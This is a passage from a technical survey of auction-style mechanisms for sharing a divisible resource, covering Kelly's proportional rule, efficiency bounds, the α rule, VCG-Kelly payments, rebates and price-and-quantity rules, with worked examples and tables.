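In his thesis, Johari also works out the exact worst case for each rule in the class. His formula simplifies to

(1 + 2√ψ)/(1 + √ψ)²,

where ψ is the highest elasticity at any total of bids. For D = θ/√p this is about 0.657, which happens to equal the bound of 4√2 − 5 for elastic supply. If ψ has no upper limit, the rule guarantees nothing.

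Johari shows a counterpart of the theorem for sellers who compete to meet a fixed demand: his rule is the best in a class with similar conditions. Johari and Tsitsiklis report that in a network with separate bids at each link, using Kelly's rule at every link minimises the worst-case loss.

### Why richer bids do not help under a single price

Johari and Tsitsiklis point out that if bidders submit whole demand curves and the manager sets a single price, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. They adapt an argument by the economists Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer to show that almost any division of the resource can then be a Nash equilibrium.

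Suppose that two bidders with utilities 3x and 2x share a capacity of 1. Bidder 1 submits the demand curve 0.1 − 0.9(p − 1), and bidder 2 submits 0.9 − 0.05(p − 1). The price is 1, and bidder 1 gets only a tenth of the resource, although it values the resource more. Bidder 2's demand hardly falls as the price rises, so bidder 1 would have to raise the price by 1 to gain another 0.05 units. Bidder 1's payoff at price p is (3 − p)(0.05 + 0.05p), which is highest at p = 1. Bidder 2's payoff is (2 − p) × 0.9p until it holds the whole resource, and this is also highest at p = 1. Neither bidder gains by changing its curve, and the efficiency ratio is 0.7.

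If bidder 2's utility is 0.3x, other straight-line demand curves, each described by only two numbers, support the same division, with a ratio of 0.19. Under Kelly's rule, a bidder cannot choose the steepness of its demand curve separately from its amount, so it cannot make extra units as expensive for its rival.

### A family of surrogate utilities

Caragiannis and colleagues replace Kelly's surrogate θ ln x with

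θ x^(1−α)/(1 − α),

where the manager fixes α between 0 and 1 in advance. Its slope is θx^(−α). At α = 1 the slope is θ/x, which is the slope of Kelly's surrogate.

As under Kelly's rule, the price per unit is the multiplier of the surrogate problem. Every bidder with a positive amount has θ_r x_r^(−α) = p, so x_r = (θ_r/p)^(1/α). Write t_r = θ_r^(1/α) for the rescaled bid and T for the sum of the rescaled bids. With a capacity of 1, the amounts add up to 1 when

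x_r = t_r/T and p = T^α.

With α = 1/2, bids of 3 and 1 have rescaled values of 9 and 1. The first bidder gets 90% of the resource and the second 10%, where Kelly's rule would give them 75% and 25%. The price is √10, or about 3.16, so they pay 2.85 and 0.32.

A smaller α reduces each bidder's power over the price. At price p, the others demand an amount proportional to p^(−1/α), so a 1% rise in the price cuts their demand by about 1/α percent. With α = 1/4, they give up about 4% of what they hold, compared with 1% under Kelly's rule. A bidder that wants more therefore has to push the price up less, and its marginal cost is

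p(1 + α x_r/(1 − x_r)).

A bidder with half of the resource has a marginal cost of 1.25p at α = 1/4 and 1.01p at α = 0.01.

Setting marginal utility equal to this cost gives the equilibrium condition

U_r′(x_r) × (1 − x_r)/(1 − (1 − α)x_r) = p.

A bidder that receives nothing has U_r′(0) ≤ p. These are the optimality conditions of a welfare problem with modified utilities, as in Hajek and Gopalakrishnan's theorem for Kelly's rule. The left side is the slope of the modified utility, and the price is its Lagrange multiplier. A Nash equilibrium therefore exists whenever 0 < α ≤ 1, and it is unique if utilities are strictly increasing and differentiable.

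In the running example, the equilibrium moves towards the social optimum as α falls.

| | Bidder 1 receives | Bidder 2 receives | Price | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (Kelly) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 2.00 | −2.720 |
| α = 1/4 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 3.32 | −2.577 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.794 | 0.206 | 4.85 | −2.503 |
| Social optimum | 0.800 | 0.200 | 5.00 | −2.502 |

The price also approaches 5, the multiplier of the true welfare problem, because both bidders hold a positive share at the optimum, so αx_r/(1 − x_r) shrinks to zero for each of them.

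If one bidder receives the whole resource at the optimum, the price can stay below the multiplier. With utilities 3x and 2x, the multiplier is 3, but the price tends to 2 as α falls to zero, because bidder 1's share approaches 1 fast enough that αx_1/(1 − x_1) tends to 1/2 instead of zero. At α = 0.01, bidder 1 receives 98% of the resource, total utility is 99.3% of the maximum, and the price is just under 2.

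### The guarantee for each α

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the efficiency ratio is always at least

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²,

provided that utilities are concave and worth zero at zero. Linear utilities are again the worst case, by the same tangent argument as for Kelly's rule. As before, the worst market has one bidder of slope 1, with share s, and very many tiny bidders with slopes just above the price. The price is (1 − s)/(1 − (1 − α)s), and total utility is s + (1 − s)p. This is lowest when s = 1/(1 + √α), and the price is then the same number.

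| α | Large bidder's share, and price | Efficiency ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.992 |

The guarantee is tight, because markets with more and more tiny bidders come arbitrarily close to it. The worst-case loss is a fraction α/(1 + √α)² of the maximum total utility, so a manager who wants to lose at most 1% can choose α = 0.01.

A small α makes the division very sensitive to the bids. With utilities 3x and 2x and α = 0.01, the equilibrium bids are about 2.00 and 1.92, yet the shares are 98% and 2%. Raising one bid by 1% multiplies the ratio of that bidder's share to the other's by about 2.7. The guarantee assumes that bidders choose their equilibrium bids exactly, so it does not cover small mistakes.

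### Why this does not contradict the 2009 theorem

In terms of the rescaled bids, the α rule gives a bidder the demand curve t/p^(1/α). Johari and Tsitsiklis use these curves as an example of rules in their class, but only for α of at least 1. The elasticity ψ of the price is then α, and Johari's worst-case formula is the same as the one for the α rule. The two papers cover different parts of one family. The guarantee is 5/9 at α = 4 and 3/4 at α = 1, and it approaches 1 as α approaches 0.

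When α < 1, the price rises less than proportionally with the rescaled bids, and the concavity condition fails. A bidder then pays t_r T^(α−1), which is concave in its rescaled bid t_r. With α = 1/4 and a rival whose rescaled bid is 1, raising t_r from 0 to 1 costs about 0.59, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.28. A bidder with almost no use for the resource has a payoff of roughly minus its payment, so its payoff is convex.

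Relabelling the bids cannot bring the rule into the class, because the 2009 theorem requires demand curves of the form θ/B(p) with a concave B. Here B would be proportional to p^(1/α), which is convex when α is below 1.

An equilibrium still exists because the payoff has only one peak. The slope of bidder r's payoff in t_r has the same sign as

U_r′(x_r)(T − t_r) − T^α(T − t_r + αt_r).

As t_r rises, the first term never increases, because marginal utility never increases and the others' total T − t_r is fixed. The second term strictly increases. The payoff can therefore switch from rising to falling but not back, so the bid where its slope is zero is the best one. Johari and Tsitsiklis use full concavity in their proof both to find equilibria and to show that the allocation is proportional. In his thesis, Johari calls the concavity requirements "certainly a debatable point".

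The thesis itself contains a single-price rule that violates the concavity condition and beats 3/4, but only for two bidders. The manager fixes a number γ between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 pays θ_1 − γθ_2, or nothing if this is negative, and bidder 2 pays θ_2 − γθ_1 in the same way. The manager divides the resource in proportion to the payments. A bidder with a share strictly between 0 and 1 then satisfies

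U_r′(x_r)(1 − (1 − γ)x_r/C) = p.

With γ = 0 this is Kelly's rule, and as γ approaches 1 the efficiency ratio approaches 1. For utilities 3x and 2x and γ = 1/2, the equilibrium bids are 2.16 and 1.44, the payments are 1.44 and 0.36, and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The efficiency ratio is 0.93, compared with 0.87 under Kelly's rule. A second reason this rule is outside the 2009 class is that the amount a bidder demands at a given price depends on its rival's bid as well as its own. Johari's proof works only for two bidders, and he left the case of more bidders open. The α rule achieves the same aim for any number of bidders.

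### What breaks at α = 0

As α approaches 0, the α rule approaches a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins everything and tied bidders share equally. The rule's guarantee approaches 1, but the auction itself has no such guarantee.

Caragiannis and colleagues show this with n identical bidders. Each values the resource at n per unit up to a share of 1/n and gains nothing from a larger share, so the maximum total utility is n. Suppose two bidders bid 1 and the rest bid 0. Each of the two gets half of the resource, which is worth 1 to them. Total utility is 2, so the efficiency ratio is 2/n, or 0.2 with ten bidders.

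Whether these bids are an equilibrium depends on what tied winners pay. If each winner pays its whole bid of 1, nobody can gain by changing its bid. A third bidder that also bid 1 would pay 1 for a share worth 1. But if winners pay a price of 1 per unit, as the limit of the α rule suggests, the third bidder would pay only 1/3 for a third of the resource, which is still worth 1 to it. The example therefore shows that a first-price auction with full payment can be very inefficient, but it doesn't show this for the uniform-price version.

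A different problem with the uniform-price version is that it may have no equilibrium. With utilities 3x and 2x, bidder 1 wants to bid just above bidder 2, but there is no smallest bid above bidder 2's. If the two tie at a price below 3, bidder 1 gains by bidding slightly more, and if they tie at 3 or above, bidder 2 loses money. For any positive α, a bidder who bids slightly less loses only part of its share, and an equilibrium exists.

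### Revenue

A lower α also raises the guaranteed revenue. With linear utilities, the VCG mechanism collects the second-highest slope. Under the α rule, the bidder with that slope holds at most half of the resource, so its marginal cost is at most (1 + α)p. The price is therefore at least 1/(1 + α) of the VCG revenue. This bound rises from 50% under Kelly's rule to 80% at α = 1/4. With utilities 3x and 2x, the manager collects 1.20 under Kelly's rule, 1.82 at α = 1/4 and 2 under VCG.

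Caragiannis and colleagues prove the same bound for two bidders with any concave utilities. For n bidders with identical concave utilities, the fraction is at least (n − 1)/(n − 1 + α). With five bidders and α = 1/4, this is 94%. For three or more bidders with different nonlinear utilities, their bound depends on the equilibrium shares and can weaken as the number of bidders grows.

### Simulations with bidders who learn

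Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated repeated bidding. Each bidder had utility ζx^β, where ζ was a random number, and chose bids between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The bidders used Hedge, a learning algorithm that puts more weight on bids that would have done well in earlier rounds. With five bidders and β equal to 0.5, 0.75 or 1, the most that any bidder could gain by switching to its best bid shrank towards zero over the rounds.

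They then compared average total utility for four values of α and for 2, 3, 5 and 10 bidders. When every ζ came from the same range, 0 to 1, α made almost no difference. With ten bidders and linear utilities, the average was 0.804 at α = 0.1 and 0.814 at α = 1. These averages seem to come from few random draws. With two bidders and linear utilities, they were about 0.89, but total utility cannot exceed the higher of the two slopes, which is only 2/3 on average.

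The choice of α mattered much more when one bidder valued the resource far more than the others did. In this experiment, one ζ was between 0.9 and 1 and the others were between 0 and 0.1. The following table gives the average total utility with linear utilities, where the maximum possible total is the highest ζ.

| α | 2 bidders | 3 bidders | 5 bidders | 10 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.922 |
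| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.898 | 0.901 | 0.877 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.807 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 0.829 | 0.718 | 0.639 | 0.504 |

A small α helped less when utilities were more strongly curved. With β = 0.5 and ten bidders, the averages were 0.918 at α = 0.1 and 0.742 under Kelly's rule. With two bidders, however, α = 0.25 did better than the smallest value, α = 0.1, for all three values of β.

The table also overstates how badly Kelly's rule does at equilibrium. The maximum total utility in these markets is at least 0.9, so any Nash equilibrium of Kelly's rule yields at least three quarters of that, or 0.675. The averages for five and ten bidders are below 0.675, so the simulated bidders were not playing the Nash equilibrium on average. The averages may include early rounds, when the algorithm was still trying many bids. The grid of bids may also have been too coarse for bidders whose utility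 for the whole resource was at most 0.1, because the smallest positive bid was 0.01.

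## Rules that charge different prices and restore the optimum

The α rule charges all bidders the same price per unit and brings total utility close to the maximum but generally does not reach it. A manager who charges bidders different prices per unit can reach the social optimum exactly, and each bidder still sends only one number.

### Marginal price and average price

A bidder buys a little more if its marginal utility exceeds its marginal price, the rate at which its payment rises with the amount it receives. Its average price, the payment divided by the amount, does not affect this choice. Under Kelly's rule all bidders pay the same average price p, but the marginal price p/(1 − x_r/C) is higher for bidders who receive more.

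Suppose instead that the payment rule gives every bidder the same marginal price g. The equilibrium conditions are then

U_r′(x_r) = g if x_r > 0;

U_r′(0) ≤ g if x_r = 0.

If the manager allocates the whole capacity, these are the optimality conditions of the welfare problem, with g as the multiplier. The equilibrium is therefore a social optimum, regardless of what the bidders pay on average.

Maheswaran and Başar (2006), in *Efficient signal proportional allocation (ESPA) mechanisms*, introduced a class of rules with this property. The simplest one divides a single unit in proportion to the bids, as Kelly's rule does, and changes only the payment. Let θ_r be bidder r's bid, S_r the sum of the others' bids and T the sum of all bids. Bidder r receives θ_r/T and pays

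S_r ln(1 + θ_r/S_r).

When bidder r raises its bid, its amount grows at the rate S_r/T² and its payment at the rate S_r/T. Its marginal price is the payment rate divided by the amount rate, which is T. Since T is the total of all bids, every bidder faces the same marginal price.

The logarithm comes from charging for each small piece of the resource separately. If a bidder holds an amount z and the others bid S in total, Kelly's price is S/(1 − z). Kelly's rule applies that price to everything the bidder holds, so buying more also raises the price of the earlier units. The logarithmic rule charges each piece at the price that applied when the bidder added it. Integrating S/(1 − z) from z = 0 to z = x gives S ln(1/(1 − x)), which is the payment above. When S = 1, half of the resource costs 1 under Kelly's rule and 0.69 under the logarithmic rule, and 0.8 of it costs 4 and 1.61 respectively.

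In the running example, the bids must sum to the multiplier, 5, and the shares must be 0.8 and 0.2, so the bids are 4 and 1.

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | 4 | 1 |
| Amount | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Marginal price | 5 | 5 |
| Payment | 1.61 | 0.89 |
| Average price | 2.01 | 4.46 |

Price takers make the same bids under Kelly's rule, where each bidder pays its bid. Here, bidder 1 has no reason to bid less than 4. Its payoff is −2.54 if it bids 3, −2.50 if it bids 4 and −2.52 if it bids 5.

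Bidder 1 pays less than half as much per unit as bidder 2 on average. Its first piece costs 1 per unit and its last costs 5, while bidder 2's pieces cost between 4 and 5. Yang and Hajek (*Revenue and Stability of a Mechanism for Efficient Allocation*, 2006) prove that larger bidders get such a discount whenever the marginal price depends only on the total of the bids. Caragiannis and colleagues object to the discount, arguing that a fixed price per unit matters for fairness and regulation. They also find the payment formula too complex.

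### The VCG payment with one-number bids

The logarithmic payment is also a VCG payment. Under VCG, bidder r pays the others' maximum total utility if r were absent, minus their total utility at the chosen allocation. Its payoff is therefore

U_r(x_r) + the others' reported utilities − a term that r cannot affect.

The manager maximises the total of the reported utilities. If bidder r reports truthfully, the manager is maximising r's own payoff, so r cannot gain by reporting falsely.

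Yang and Hajek, and independently Johari and Tsitsiklis, applied VCG payments to one-number bids. The manager maximises the sum of the surrogate utilities, as in Kelly's decomposition, but computes the VCG payments as if the surrogates were the true utilities. Yang and Hajek called this the VCG-Kelly mechanism.

With surrogates θ ln x and one unit to divide, another bidder s gets θ_s/S_r if bidder r is absent and θ_s/T if r is present. Bidder s therefore loses θ_s ln(T/S_r) in surrogate utility, and the losses of all the other bidders add up to S_r ln(T/S_r), the logarithmic payment. In the running example, bidder 1's presence cuts bidder 2's amount from 1 to 0.2. This lowers bidder 2's utility by ln 5, or 1.61, which is what bidder 1 pays.

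In that example the surrogates equal the true utilities. In general they match only in slope, and the payments then differ from true VCG payments. For utilities 4√x and 2√x, VCG and the logarithmic rule both allocate 0.8 and 0.2, but VCG charges the two users 1.11 and 0.42, while the logarithmic rule charges them 0.72 and 0.40.

With one-number bids, VCG also loses its main advantage, because bidders no longer have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The results therefore concern Nash equilibria. Given the others' bids, bidder r wants the allocation that maximises the sum of its own true utility and the others' surrogates. It can obtain that allocation as long as the surrogate family offers every positive slope at every amount. Johari and Tsitsiklis conclude that the bids form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the allocation maximises this sum for every bidder.

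The social optimum passes this test if each bidder chooses the surrogate whose slope at the optimum equals the bidder's marginal utility. So an efficient Nash equilibrium exists for one resource, a network, and any other convex set of feasible allocations that meets Slater's condition.

Yang and Hajek's 2006 paper proves a converse for rules that divide one resource in proportion to the bids. It assumes that payments are smooth, that a bid of zero costs nothing, and that a bidder's marginal price never falls as its bid rises. If such a rule always has a unique and efficient equilibrium for smooth, strictly concave utilities with infinite slope at zero, it must give all bidders the same marginal price at every set of bids. This is because any set of positive bids is an equilibrium for some such utilities, and efficiency there requires equal marginal prices.

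### Bluffs, and how much competition the result needs

Other equilibria can be very inefficient. Suppose bidders 1 and 2 have utilities 3x and 2x under the logarithmic rule, and bidder 1 bids nothing while bidder 2 bids 3. Bidder 2 gets the whole resource and pays nothing, because the other bids total zero. Bidder 1 would pay at least 3 per unit for any share, so it gains nothing by bidding. Total utility is 2, when it could be 3. If bidder 2's utility were 0.03x, the same bids would still be an equilibrium, with 1% of the maximum total utility.

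Yang and Hajek call this a bluff, because bidder 2 signals a marginal utility that it does not have. They show that bluffs cannot occur if at least two bidders have infinite marginal utility at zero. The equilibrium is then unique and efficient. With fewer than two such bidders, there are infinitely many equilibria.

Two such bidders are enough because each always buys something. Every bidder then has at least one active rival, and its best response sets its marginal utility equal to that rival's surrogate slope. The manager's allocation gives all active bidders the same surrogate slope, so their true marginal utilities are equal too.

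Maheswaran and Başar rule out bluffs by having the manager place a small bid ε, which also gives a lone bidder a best bid under Kelly's rule. With ε = 0.03, a bidder with utility 2x that bids 3 would face a marginal price of 3.03 and do better to bid less. At the only equilibrium, the bidder with utility 3x bids 2.97, receives 99% of the resource and pays about 0.14. The equilibrium becomes efficient as ε shrinks to zero. Yang and Hajek instead add two fictitious bidders with small logarithmic utilities, which gives the same result in the limit.

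This difference explains an apparent conflict in Caragiannis and colleagues' comparison of mechanisms, which lists a worst-case efficiency ratio of 1 for Maheswaran and Başar's rule and 0 for one-number VCG rules. Without the manager's bid, Maheswaran and Başar's rule also has the bluffing equilibria.

### Networks

Under Kelly's rule, a game in which each bidder submits a single payment for its whole route may have no equilibrium, or one that loses nearly all the achievable welfare. The VCG-Kelly mechanism keeps the single bid and avoids both problems if, as Yang and Hajek assume, every link has two single-link bidders with infinite marginal utility at zero. Every bidder's marginal price is then the sum of the link multipliers on its route, and each efficient allocation corresponds to exactly one Nash equilibrium.

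Johari and Tsitsiklis give a more general condition for all equilibria to be efficient. If any one bidder's amount changes slightly, the other active bidders must be able to adjust theirs so that every full link stays full. Roughly, there must be more active bidders than full links. The bluff fails this condition because it has only one active bidder, so no other active bidder can adjust.

The earlier network, with one long route over two links, two short routes and utility ln x for everyone, meets the condition even though each link has only one bidder who uses no other link. If the long route's rate rises, both short rates can fall by the same amount. If one short rate rises, the long rate can fall and the other short rate can rise.

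| | Long route | Each short route |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Marginal price | 3 | 1.5 |
| Payment | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Average price | 2.43 | 0.18 |

The rates are socially optimal, whereas Kelly's rule with one bid per route gave everyone 1/2. Each short-route bidder pays little because its departure would help the others little. The long route could then expand from 1/3 to 1/2, but only by taking capacity from the other short route. The manager collects 1.05 in total, compared with 3 from price takers.

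### How much the manager collects

The choice of surrogate changes the payments but not the efficient allocation. Yang and Hajek use the same surrogates as the α rule, θx^(1−α)/(1 − α), but allow any α > 0. For α up to 1, both mechanisms turn a given set of bids into the same allocation and the same multiplier. The α rule charges the multiplier on every unit, while the VCG-Kelly mechanism charges the harm to the others' surrogates. On a single resource, bidder r's payment at an efficient equilibrium is

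μ(1 − s_r)[1 − (1 − s_r)^(α−1)]/(α − 1)

times C, where s_r is its share. For α = 1, the formula becomes μC(1 − s_r) ln(1/(1 − s_r)).

| α | Bidder 1 pays | Bidder 2 pays | Average prices | Manager collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 4.52 and 4.94 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.89 | 2.01 and 4.46 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 and 4.00 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.14 and 1.92 | 0.50 |

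In all four rows of this table for the running example, the amounts are 0.8 and 0.2 and the marginal price is 5. Yang and Hajek prove that, in general, every bidder's average price rises towards its marginal price as α falls to zero, and falls to zero as α grows without limit. The manager's revenue can therefore lie anywhere strictly between zero and the competitive level, which is μC on one resource and the sum of μ_j C_j in a network. If the cost of providing the resource is in that range, some α covers it exactly, but the manager cannot calculate this α in advance without knowing the multiplier and the equilibrium shares.

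Extreme values of α make the bids hard to use. At α = 0.1, the equilibrium bids in the running example are 4.89 and 4.26, so small errors change the shares greatly. At α = 10, the bids are 0.54 and about 0.0000005.

Yang and Hajek also show that any mechanism, even one with richer bids, has difficulty charging more than the competitive price. Suppose a mechanism has an efficient equilibrium for every set of well-behaved utilities and always lets a bidder receive nothing and pay nothing. It then has an efficient equilibrium at which nobody's average price exceeds μ by more than an arbitrarily small amount. A manager who knew the utilities could charge each bidder the full value of its share, but a rule built for those utilities would not be efficient for other utilities.

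### The limit when bidders pay exactly what they bid

Under VCG payments, a bidder does not know its payment until the others have bid. Kelly's rule avoids this uncertainty because each bidder pays its bid. Johari and Tsitsiklis report an earlier result by Maheswaran and Başar that no rule has a better worst case than Kelly's if it divides the resource proportionally and makes each payment a convex function of the bidder's own bid.

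In *Optimal Allocation of a Divisible Good to Strategic Buyers*, Sanghavi and Hajek keep each payment equal to the bid but change how the good is divided. They require a rule to allocate the whole good, give nothing for a bid of zero, and treat bidders alike. Each share must be a smooth, increasing and concave function of the bidder's own bid, and shares must not change when all bids are multiplied by the same number. For two bidders, they prove that no such rule can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum total utility.

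Linear utilities are again the worst case. Let v be the lower bid divided by the higher one, and let φ(v) be the lower bidder's share. Equal bids give equal shares, so φ(1) = 1/2, and φ(0) = 0. Because φ is concave, φ(v) is at least v/2. If the slopes are a_l for the lower bidder and a_h for the higher one, and the bids are w_l and w_h, the first-order conditions are

a_l φ′(v)/w_h = 1 and a_h φ′(v) w_l/w_h² = 1.

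Dividing one by the other gives w_l/w_h = a_l/a_h, so v is also the ratio of the slopes, whatever φ is. The efficiency ratio is then

1 − (1 − v)φ(v) ≤ 1 − (1 − v)v/2.

At v = 1/2 the right side is 7/8. The rule φ(v) = v/2 attains this bound. It gives the lower bidder w_l/(2w_h) and the higher bidder the rest. When one slope is half the other, the weaker bidder gets 1/4 under this rule and 1/3 under Kelly's, where φ(v) = v/(1 + v).

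In the running example, the bids under Sanghavi and Hajek's rule are about 1.69 and 1, and the bidders receive 0.703 and 0.297. Total utility is −2.62, compared with −2.72 under Kelly's rule and −2.50 at the optimum. With utilities 3x and 2x, the efficiency ratio is 0.889, compared with 0.867 under Kelly's rule. The bidder with utility 2x pays 2/3 for a third of the resource, which is what the third is worth to it, so its payoff is zero. The same is true of any lower bidder with linear utility.

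Sanghavi and Hajek extend the rule to any number of bidders. Its worst-case ratio is 0.8737 for three bidders and 0.8735 for four, and their numerical results suggest that it falls no further with more bidders. They do not prove that the extended rule is the best for three or more bidders. They also leave open whether the 7/8 limit still holds if the shares may depend on the scale of the bids.

### Personal prices set in advance

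In *Price Differentiation in the Kelly Mechanism*, Ma, Chiu and colleagues let the manager set a separate price for each bidder before the bidding. Bidder r pays q_r per ticket, and the manager divides the resource in proportion to the tickets each bidder buys. With equal prices, this is Kelly's rule. Every choice of positive prices leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium, and any division of the whole resource that does not give everything to one bidder is the equilibrium for some prices.

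If every bidder receives a positive amount at the social optimum, the equilibrium is optimal exactly when each price q_r is proportional to C − x_r at the optimum. In the running example the prices must be in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8, so bidder 2 pays four times as much per ticket. With prices of 1 and 4, the bidders buy 0.8 and 0.2 tickets and each pay 0.8.

To set these prices, the manager would have to know the optimum already. It can, however, infer marginal utilities from ticket sales, because at equilibrium bidder r's marginal utility is q_r/(C − x_r) times the number of tickets sold. Starting from Kelly's rule, where the amounts are 2/3 and 1/3 and the bids total 2, the manager would infer marginal utilities of 6 and 3, so it would lower bidder 1's price. This assumes that bidders respond only to the current prices and do not bid to influence later ones.

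### Returning the money

In some settings nobody wants the revenue. *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (Thirumulanathan, Vinay and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of users who share a channel among themselves and an organisation that distributes funds to its departments. The manager can rebate part of the money without changing anyone's incentives if each bidder's rebate depends only on the others' bids.

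Suppose a third bidder with utility ln x joins the running example under the logarithmic rule. The bids are 4, 1 and 1, and the payments are 2.20, 0.91 and 0.91, or 4.02 in total. The manager could give each bidder a third of the total the other two would have paid without that bidder. The rebates are then 0.46, 0.83 and 0.83, which return about 53% of the money. The rebates can never add up to more than the total collected, because under this rule the total payment does not fall when a bidder joins.

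With only two bidders, the manager cannot pay any rebates. If bidder 1 bids zero, bidder 2 has no rival and pays nothing, so there is no money to return. Neither rebate can be negative, because with a negative rebate a bidder who bids zero would do better to stay away. Bidder 1's rebate must therefore be zero. Since it depends only on bidder 2's bid, it must also be zero when bidder 1 bids more than zero.

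Green and Laffont proved that if the set of possible utilities is rich enough, no mechanism can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, allocate efficiently and balance the budget. The theorem applies to one-number VCG rules when the true utilities belong to the surrogate family, because truthful bidding is then a dominant strategy. These rules therefore cannot return all the payments in general, and Thirumulanathan and colleagues try to return as much as possible. They restrict rebates to linear functions of the others' bids, ranked by size, and find the coefficients with a convex program. The program has a constraint for every possible set of bids, so they solve it approximately by sampling a finite number of constraints.

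### Bids that name a price and a quantity

If bidders send a few extra numbers, the manager can charge everyone the same price and still reach the optimum. In one rule from Yang and Hajek's 2006 paper, every bidder sends a number w_r, and the manager divides the resource in proportion to these numbers. Two of the bidders also suggest a price, and everyone pays the higher of the two prices for each unit.

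At an equilibrium the two suggested prices must be equal, because the bidder with the higher one would otherwise lower it. Neither bidder can then lower the price alone. If the common price were below μ, some bidder would want more than its share and raise its w_r. If it were above μ, some bidder would want less and lower its w_r. The price is therefore μ, and the allocation is the social optimum. In the running example both suggested prices are 5, and the bidders pay 4 and 1.

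This rule uses n + 2 numbers for n bidders. A variant in which one bidder suggests the price for the others needs n + 1. Yang and Hajek cite a result by Reichelstein and Reiter that this is the minimum for an efficient rule with a uniform price at equilibrium. The VCG-Kelly mechanism needs only n numbers because it does not charge a uniform price. Yang and Hajek point out that, unusually, the bidders who suggest prices must balance supply and demand instead of trying to minimise their own price.

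Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2014), in *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, extend the idea to networks. Each bidder states a demand and a price for every link on its route. The manager scales all the demands by a common factor until the first link is full. For each link, let P be the average price that the other bidders quoted, p_r bidder r's own quote and z the link's spare capacity. Bidder r pays

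x_r P + (p_r − P)² + ηP(p_r − P)z,

where η is a small positive constant. At an equilibrium, this rule enforces the four optimality conditions of the welfare problem one by one:

1. Feasibility holds for any messages, because the scaling keeps every link within its capacity.
2. Stationarity holds because P does not depend on bidder r's own messages. The bidder faces fixed prices and adjusts its demand until its marginal utility equals their sum along the route.
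3. Dual feasibility holds because the manager accepts only prices of at least zero.
4. Complementary slackness follows from the last two terms. The squared term makes all the quotes for a link equal. If the link had spare capacity and a positive price, a bidder could gain by quoting slightly less, so the price must be zero.

The prices at any Nash equilibrium are therefore the link multipliers, and every equilibrium allocation is the social optimum. The proof assumes that utilities are strictly concave with finite slope at zero, and that at the optimum every link has at least two bidders with positive amounts.

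Such proofs depend on the details of the payment. Kakhbod and Teneketzis earlier proposed a rule with prices and quantities. *Correction to "An Efficient Game Form for Unicast Service Provisioning"* (2009) replaced its payment function because the original was not differentiable in the allocations. According to Thirumulanathan and colleagues, Kakhbod and Teneketzis's rule may also allocate more than the capacity when the messages are not at equilibrium, which the scaling step prevents.

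Price-and-quantity rules can also return all the money at equilibrium. In *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017), each bidder's equilibrium payment on a single resource is the multiplier μ times its amount minus an equal share. The payments add up to zero, as if each bidder owned an equal share and traded at the price μ. In the running example, bidder 1's payment to bidder 2 is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos's version, each bidder also submits a guess of the scaling factor, and its refund is calculated from the others' messages. Under this version, bidder 1's payment to bidder 2 would be 3.

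These rules require more communication than Kelly's. In Sinha and Anastasopoulos's first version, a bidder whose route crosses 81 links sends 82 numbers. *Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (2019) presents a mechanism whose message size grows linearly with the number of bidders. Every Nash equilibrium of that mechanism also satisfies the full set of optimality conditions.

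Nash equilibrium assumes that bidders know one another's utilities. Sinha and Anastasopoulos call this assumption a "serious problem in this entire line of research" and suggest a model in which bidders have only probabilistic beliefs about each other.

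## Bidders with private information or limited budgets

The guarantees so far are for Nash equilibria in fixed bids, and they assume that bidders know one another's utilities and can pay any sum they find worthwhile. A company buying bandwidth may have only a rough idea of its rivals' needs and a limited budget. When bidders have private information, the proven guarantee for one resource falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If they have budgets, the ordinary efficiency ratio can be close to zero, so researchers use a different measure of welfare.

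### Random bids and unknown rivals

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, bidders may choose their bids at random, independently of one another, and none can raise its expected payoff by switching to another bid. Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014), in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, prove that with one resource and concave utilities, every mixed equilibrium is pure. For any positive total of the others' bids, a bidder's share is a strictly concave function of its own bid. The bidder's expected payoff, averaged over the possible totals, is therefore also strictly concave, so the bidder has a single best bid and no reason to randomise.

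When bidders have private information, the equilibrium concept is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each bidder's utility function is drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows, but only that bidder knows the function drawn. A strategy is a rule that assigns a bid to each utility function the bidder might have. At equilibrium, each of these bids maximises the bidder's expected payoff given the others' rules. The efficiency ratio becomes the expected total utility at equilibrium divided by the expected maximum total utility.

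Suppose the capacity is 1, bidder 1 has utility x, and bidder 2 has utility 4x or x with equal probability. If bidder 1 knew bidder 2's utility, it would bid 0.16 against 4x and 0.25 against x. Without knowing, it bids 0.213, while bidder 2 bids 0.710 if its utility is 4x and 0.249 if it is x. Bidder 2 receives 77% of the resource when its utility is 4x, compared with 80% if both utilities were known. The efficiency ratio is 0.862, compared with 0.88 for known utilities.

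Bidder 1's first-order condition holds only on average. Bidding a little more would bring it utility at a rate of 0.83 per unit of money when bidder 2's utility is 4x and 1.17 when bidder 2's utility is x. The tangent argument behind the 3/4 bound also fails under private information, because the amount a bidder receives is random and there is no single tangent.

### One alternative bid for each bidder

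The proofs for private information use a cruder argument. Each bidder's equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the payoff from any alternative bid, so it is enough to find one alternative that yields a decent payoff. Adding up these inequalities over all bidders gives a lower bound on total utility.

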